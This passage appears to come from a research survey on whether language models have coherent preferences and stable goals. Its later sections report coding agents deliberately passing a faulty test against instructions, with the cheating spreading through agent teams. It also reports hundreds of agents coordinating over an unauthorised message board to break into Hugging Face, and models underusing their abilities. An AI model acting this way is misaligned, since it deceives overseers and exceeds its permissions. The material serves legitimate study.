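This model's choices also depended heavily on its instructions. When Tak and colleagues told it to express fear, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the certain payment. Yet its overall compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A change in the prompt can therefore replace one fairly coherent set of preferences with another.

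### Improving an outcome by degrees

Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to look for inconsistencies that the earlier method might miss. For each statement they took from Mazeika and colleagues' list, they made a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. They kept the 100 ladders whose order another language model, GPT-5.5, reliably recognised.

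They then compared every rung with the same 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times. Each ladder therefore has seven win rates against each comparison statement, and these should never fall as the rungs get better. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass the test, but they would fail if the fifth were 0.48, below the fourth.

On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these series passed. Yet the models picked the better of two rungs on the same ladder 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. A statistical model that used a rung's position also predicted held-out answers well. Given one answer that favoured the ladder and one that didn't, it assigned the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% after Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the rungs. A utility function can therefore predict most choices even when there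 are many inconsistencies among them.

The share of series that passed depended more on reasoning than on size:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning improved the score of every model in the table except GLM-4.5. GPT-5.4 scored worse than the smaller Mini version both with and without reasoning, which counts against the claim that coherence simply rises with scale. But Ajayi and colleagues warn that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

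The 59.5% figure probably exaggerates how incoherent the models are. A fall in win rate from 0.50 to 0.48 counts as a failure, but it doesn't create a cycle of preferences. For a cycle, the model would have to choose the fourth rung over the comparison statement more than half the time, choose that statement over the fifth rung more than half the time, and still prefer the fifth rung to the fourth. On average, the win rates also stayed close to a steadily rising curve. But the test may also overstate coherence, because a series that never changes passes. Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, had notably flat win rates.

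Results varied widely by topic. With reasoning on, an average of 89% of the series about life and species passed, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Opus 4.6 scored 100% on life and species and 47% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that results vary because models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. Whatever the cause, a model's coherence score on one set of outcomes may be a poor predictor of its score on another.

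### Economic content and irrelevant features

A coherence score usually combines a model's response to what the options are worth with its response to how they appear on the page. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) separated the two. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

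The models handled the economic content almost perfectly. All twelve preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. When a portfolio gradually improved, their preferences switched to it, as continuity requires. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.

Two other tests went much worse. In one, options A and B were the same portfolio, so each label should have received the same probability. In the other, the experimenters added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both of the others, which should have left the odds between those two unchanged. On both tests a perfect score is 1:

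| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical options | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

Given two identical portfolios, Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always chose the same label. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which is what a model would score if adding the useless third option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Such a change often doesn't affect the choice, because odds of 1,000 to 1 that fall to 67 to 1 still favour the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't.

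The transitivity scores average over both ways of labelling the options, much as Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders. A user sees only one labelling, and when two portfolios are almost equally good, the labelling may decide which one the model chooses. A seller who always gave the slightly worse portfolio the favoured label might be able to trade a model down to worse and worse portfolios in small steps, and the averaged scores would not reveal this money pump.

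Nor does the study test for preferential gaps. Its "completeness" score measures only whether a model answers with one of the listed labels.

All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Consider a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with 6% and 10%. With the β of 0.003 that they found for Qwen 3 (14B), the riskier portfolio wins by 7.0 to 5.6. With GPT-4o's 0.007, the safer one wins by 5.0 to 3.0. A customer could therefore get a different portfolio just by asking a different company's model.

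It isn't always clear which features are irrelevant. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models were more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt associated the purchase with pleasure as when it associated it with practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect. This difference could still be coherent, because a treat may be a different outcome from a routine purchase, just as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home. The smaller effect of paying with a gift card instead of a checking account is harder to justify this way.

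### Whether cycles are unavoidable

Before most of these measurements, in 2024, Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, had argued that the way language models produce text guarantees intransitive choices. A model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives to possible next words instead of on the expected value of each action. Suppose its probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to rank three actions:

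| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A is above B in the first and third rankings, so the model prefers A to B with probability 0.6. Adding up the other rows shows that it also prefers B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.6. If it always gives its most probable answer, its preferences form a cycle, and it will pay to trade around it. Alice, Bob and Carol's majority votes formed a cycle in the same way, except that here rankings take the place of voters.

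The example shows that a model can have cycles, but not that it must. If one ranking had a probability above one half, the most probable answer would agree with that ranking for every pair. Goldstein replies that training pushes models to spread their probability more widely, because that is how they predict varied text accurately. Later results on preferences mostly go against this empirical claim. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions in separate conversations, where Goldstein expected cycles, but found very few in the largest models. Buchanan and Foster also found few.

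Goldstein's title is still literally correct about the models tested so far, since even a rare cycle departs from ideal rationality. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 how to exploit language models' intransitive preferences with money pumps. Goldstein's parallel argument about probabilities has held up better. Andrews also summarises work by Paleka and colleagues, who found substantial inconsistencies between models' forecasts of related events, even when the models reasoned at length. But other researchers have reduced such inconsistencies through training, so the inconsistencies do not seem to be an unavoidable consequence of predicting words.

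Goldstein also suggested that incoherence might prevent a language model from having any beliefs or desires, but allowed that an agent might exist within a single conversation. The first suggestion is now less persuasive for preferences, because many models' preferences are at least as consistent as those of people, who are generally accepted to be agents.

### Offering models what they prefer

A ranking that predicts a model's answers might not influence anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this by offering seven models their preferred outcomes as rewards for good work. The models included DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

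They first fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes concerned saving the lives of people of various religions and nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. Seven models and four groups of outcomes gave 28 sets of utilities. On average these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices correctly, and the least accurate set predicted 88.9%. By the usual standard, the models had coherent preferences.

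Next, the models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. In the prompt, each task was a competition, and a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

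If the models had cared about the outcomes as their answers suggested, the pieces they wrote for preferred outcomes should have won more often. Those pieces won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), averaged across models, tasks and groups of outcomes and excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

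The judges could detect differences in quality, and the models could produce them. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons using the same tasks:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
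| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Urging the models to make an effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. For example, it made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

Larger differences in utility did not produce more wins, which suggests that the differences were not too small to matter. The models did no better work when the reward was saving 1,000 human lives than when the competition had no stated reward. They were capable of better work, since urging them improved it. Letting them reason before writing essays, which gave them a chance to consider the stakes, made no difference either.

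The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. Their writing suggests otherwise, because it was worse when the promised outcome was harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may have been a mild form of refusal. A model could react to an obviously harmful request even if it gave no weight to the difference between two acceptable outcomes.

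A conscientious human translator might also do equally good work for a charity they love and one they merely tolerate, so a preference need not act as an incentive in every setting. However, a few words of encouragement improved these models' work, so they were not already doing their best for both causes. Their rankings could therefore have affected the quality of their work, but did not.

Other studies also find that models' elicited preferences only partly predict their behavior. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted which donations they advised and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to direct questions about their preferences with their choices in strategic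 games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment when asked directly than when playing.

### What a good fit shows

These results fit the view that a utility function summarises preferences without explaining them. The fitted utilities summarise thousands of answers in a few hundred numbers and predict further answers of the same kind. They predict free answers about paintings less well, and they do not predict how hard a model will work for an outcome.

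A good fit also doesn't show that the network has a single set of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. These fits don't show that Llama itself wants what each politician wants. The ranking Llama gives as an assistant may be more stable, since training has reinforced it, but a model that has learned how different people rank outcomes can give coherent answers for any of them.

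Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that the utilities correspond to something inside the models. They trained simple classifiers to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity, and in larger models the classifiers predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activity contains information about utility, but the model might not use that information to choose. Researchers could test this by altering the activity that represents an outcome's utility and checking whether the model's choices change. They could then check whether its work toward that outcome changes too.

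The incentives' lack of effect doesn't show that these models lack goals, either. Changing what would happen after the task had no effect on the essays in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, but the models wrote better essays when the instructions put more emphasis on quality. A language-model agent might therefore pursue the task in front of it while giving no weight to outcomes that it ranks consistently in a questionnaire. To find its goals, an experimenter would have to change how its actions affect the task itself, as with the flight-booking agent whose tools swap their effects.

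Zhou and Ackerman infer that troubling rankings are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for a model that writes essays, but less so for one used to make choices. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a hospital or charity used such a model to decide whom to help, its answer to a forced choice would determine who got help, and the ranking would matter whether or not the model wanted anything.

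## Whether language-model agents pursue stable goals over long tasks

A model answers a questionnaire one question at a time, but an agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, and it can lose track of its goal at any of them. If the agent does badly, we need to know why before we can tell whether it kept pursuing its goal. A flight-booking agent that returns an expensive itinerary may be bad at comparing fares, or it may compare them well but stop after looking at two. Only stopping early would suggest that it wasn't trying to find a cheap trip.

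### Using the abilities a model has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these two explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use whatever abilities and resources it has towards a goal it has been given. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

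In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so the model has to measure repeatedly to be sure which blocks are tallest. Suppose towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, the model could average 18 cm given how well it can measure, and its towers actually average 17 cm. Its score is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) ≈ 0.67.

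Everitt and colleagues first asked a model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. To find out what the model could achieve, they then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always used the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. A model that measures badly can therefore still get a perfect score if it performs as well as its measurements allow.

In the other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

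Most of the eight models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4o could build a requested pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes when they had to both plan and build, but they scored close to 1 because they built as well as they could.

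The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model, at least when stacking blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the short tasks. If it holds back there too, the score will be too high. The score also measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, and it may be trading precision for speed. A low score therefore isn't evidence of incoherence, since a utility function that values both speed and precision could fit the same behaviour.

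### Mistakes that follow from mistaken beliefs

An agent can also use all its abilities and still fail because it has a false picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers looked for such pictures inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model was given the whole of a square grid as text and had to reach a goal, choosing one move at a time. The researchers checked whether each move lay on a shortest route.

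The model made optimal moves 97% of the time on grids 7 cells wide and 79% of the time on grids 15 cells wide. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but only 67% of its moves in mazes were optimal. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first.

The model also went after keys when the grid had no door, which made them useless. It picked up the key on 17% of these trips, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

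A small neural network, trained to work out from the model's internal activity what each cell contained, was right about 70% of the time. The decoded maps put the agent and the goal close to their true positions, usually within two cells, but showed walls poorly. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been accurate, but in full mazes only 37% would have been. Many of its mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map, and someone who watched only its behaviour would have underestimated how well it pursued the goal.

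The two kinds of evidence partly conflict. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, and 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. If the model chose its moves using the decoded map, they should match that map better than the real grid. The researchers attribute the gap to their maps allowing only one position each for the agent and the goal, although the model may be unsure about both. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as optimal, so the better fit is weaker support than it seems.

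It is also unclear whether the model uses the map. Its moves didn't change when the researchers altered the activity in a single layer at the points in the text where they had read the map. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain other points.

Plans were harder to decode from the model's activity than maps. Using activity from just before the model began to reason, a decoder predicted the model's next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so there was some trace of a plan, but not a detailed one. After the model had reasoned, the decoder was much better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting long sequences. The model may work out its route mostly from scratch at each step. If so, its behaviour stays consistent partly because it rereads the same grid and instructions every time.

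### Consistent and variable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. This measure is unrelated to the axioms of expected utility theory.

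Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more variable on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or actions than usual had clearly higher error-incoherence but succeeded about as often.

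Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors from both bias and variance. As size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the remaining error on easy questions and tended to make up a larger share on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely average over several attempts, because many actions, such as payments, can't be undone and retried.

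Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But variable errors are poor evidence that a system has no goal.

One problem is arithmetical. Suppose a model's programs fail a certain test with probability p, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The bias is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so

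error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (p² + p(1 − p)) = 1 − p.

A model that fails every time scores 0 for incoherence, and one that fails once in ten attempts scores 0.9. On a single test of this kind, the more reliably a model succeeds, the more incoherent its few failures look. This can't explain the difference between shorter and longer attempts, because their success rates were similar, but it does mean that a model can pursue a goal very effectively and still score high.

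Uncertainty can also produce variable errors. A student who has no idea which answer is right may guess differently each time even though they still want to pass. Hägele and colleagues partly account for this by letting some models state how probable each answer is instead of picking one.

A more serious problem is that the measure compares separate attempts. A system could pursue one goal throughout Monday's attempt and another throughout Tuesday's, and its results would vary widely even though its goal was stable within each attempt. This matters to an operator who gives an agent a payment tool, because a single attempt in which the agent persistently pursues a bad goal could be enough to cause harm.

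Consistent errors do not show that a system has the wrong goal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, about two thirds of its failures were on tasks it never completed. The obvious explanation is that those tasks were too hard for it.

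Hägele and colleagues chose tasks that have clear right answers and that they believe involve no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They expect consistent errors to dominate when there is such a mismatch.

### Goals that change with company

A faulty test creates this kind of mismatch, because an agent can pass it only by breaking its instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. The agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. Agents that cheated deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer so that it would pass.

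Most of the experiments used OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could also read their teammates' earlier code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The network's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases. The agents' beliefs may have changed rather than their goal. An agent that wants to do whatever its operator will accept would obey the rule until it saw evidence that the operator didn't mean it. Some of the results fit this explanation. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even though they had not seen a teammate cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

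But 68% is still high, and most agents copied even a cheat that was marked as rejected in the record. Vaid suggests that the record also gives agents a method, since the teammate's code was the only code they could see that passed the faulty test. An agent that had always wanted to pass, but hadn't found an acceptable way or hadn't thought of this method, would behave similarly. As with the person who always takes cake, we can't tell from the choices alone whether the agent's goal changed or its beliefs did.

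The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. For gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, one accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 17% to 58%.

The change was also stored mainly in the conversation and mostly ended with it. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This is another reason to treat the running conversation, rather than the bare network, as the candidate agent.

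### Whether the individual or the group has the goal

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Widespread cheating wouldn't make such a network a single agent with a goal, because each member was trying to get its own code through and no shared result depended on their combined work.

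The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a better candidate for a group goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated over several days through an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and together they pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. An observer who modelled each agent separately would struggle to explain why one did work that was useful only to others, but could explain it simply by saying that the group was trying to get into the site.

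The individual agents also had goals, although Levine notes that hundreds of them got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent. Their earlier goals may have been easily replaced. Or the hack may have been a new means to a goal they already had, in which case their final goals didn't change.

So both descriptions can be right, as with the actor and the critic. The case for the group description is stronger if members make up for one another's failures. Suppose an experimenter, in a harmless setting, stopped the agents responsible for one part of a joint project. If other agents took over that part without anyone telling them to, the group would be adapting so that it could still reach its goal. If each agent carried on with only its own part, describing a group goal would add little to a description of the members.

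### What long, competent work shows

Language-model agents have become much better at long tasks. METR measures this by an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the agent is predicted to complete half of the time. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. When METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

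Success on long tasks is good evidence of one kind of consistency, which is keeping the same aim throughout a task. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the agent has to remember what it has tried. If such a task takes 500 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result, the agent would succeed only about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). To succeed half of the time, it must either make ruinous errors on fewer than about one step in 700 or notice its errors and repair them. An agent that wandered from one aim to another could hardly succeed that often.

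A time horizon given in hours, however, measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent worked, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Equal ratios between time horizons also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, reports that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

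Success on these tasks is also weak evidence of how models pursue goals that are harder to specify. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models may have pursued this goal as steadily as any other but lacked the judgement to achieve it, which is hard to determine without an automatic check.

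Even a perfect record on long tasks wouldn't establish that an agent's preferences satisfy the coherence axioms. The task supplies the goal, and the agent needs only enough consistency to reach it. An agent could debug a program for hours and still have circular preferences among hotels, or a preferential gap between a cheaper option and a faster one. It might also give no weight to the goal once the task was over.

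Finishing a long task does not show how firmly an agent held its goal, because the agent may never have had a reason to abandon it. The agents in Vaid's experiments programmed competently and mostly followed the rules until they saw a teammate get away with breaking them. A more revealing experiment would introduce a forbidden shortcut halfway through a long task, or have the user change the objective at that point, and then compare the rest of the agent's work with that of a copy given the same task without the change.
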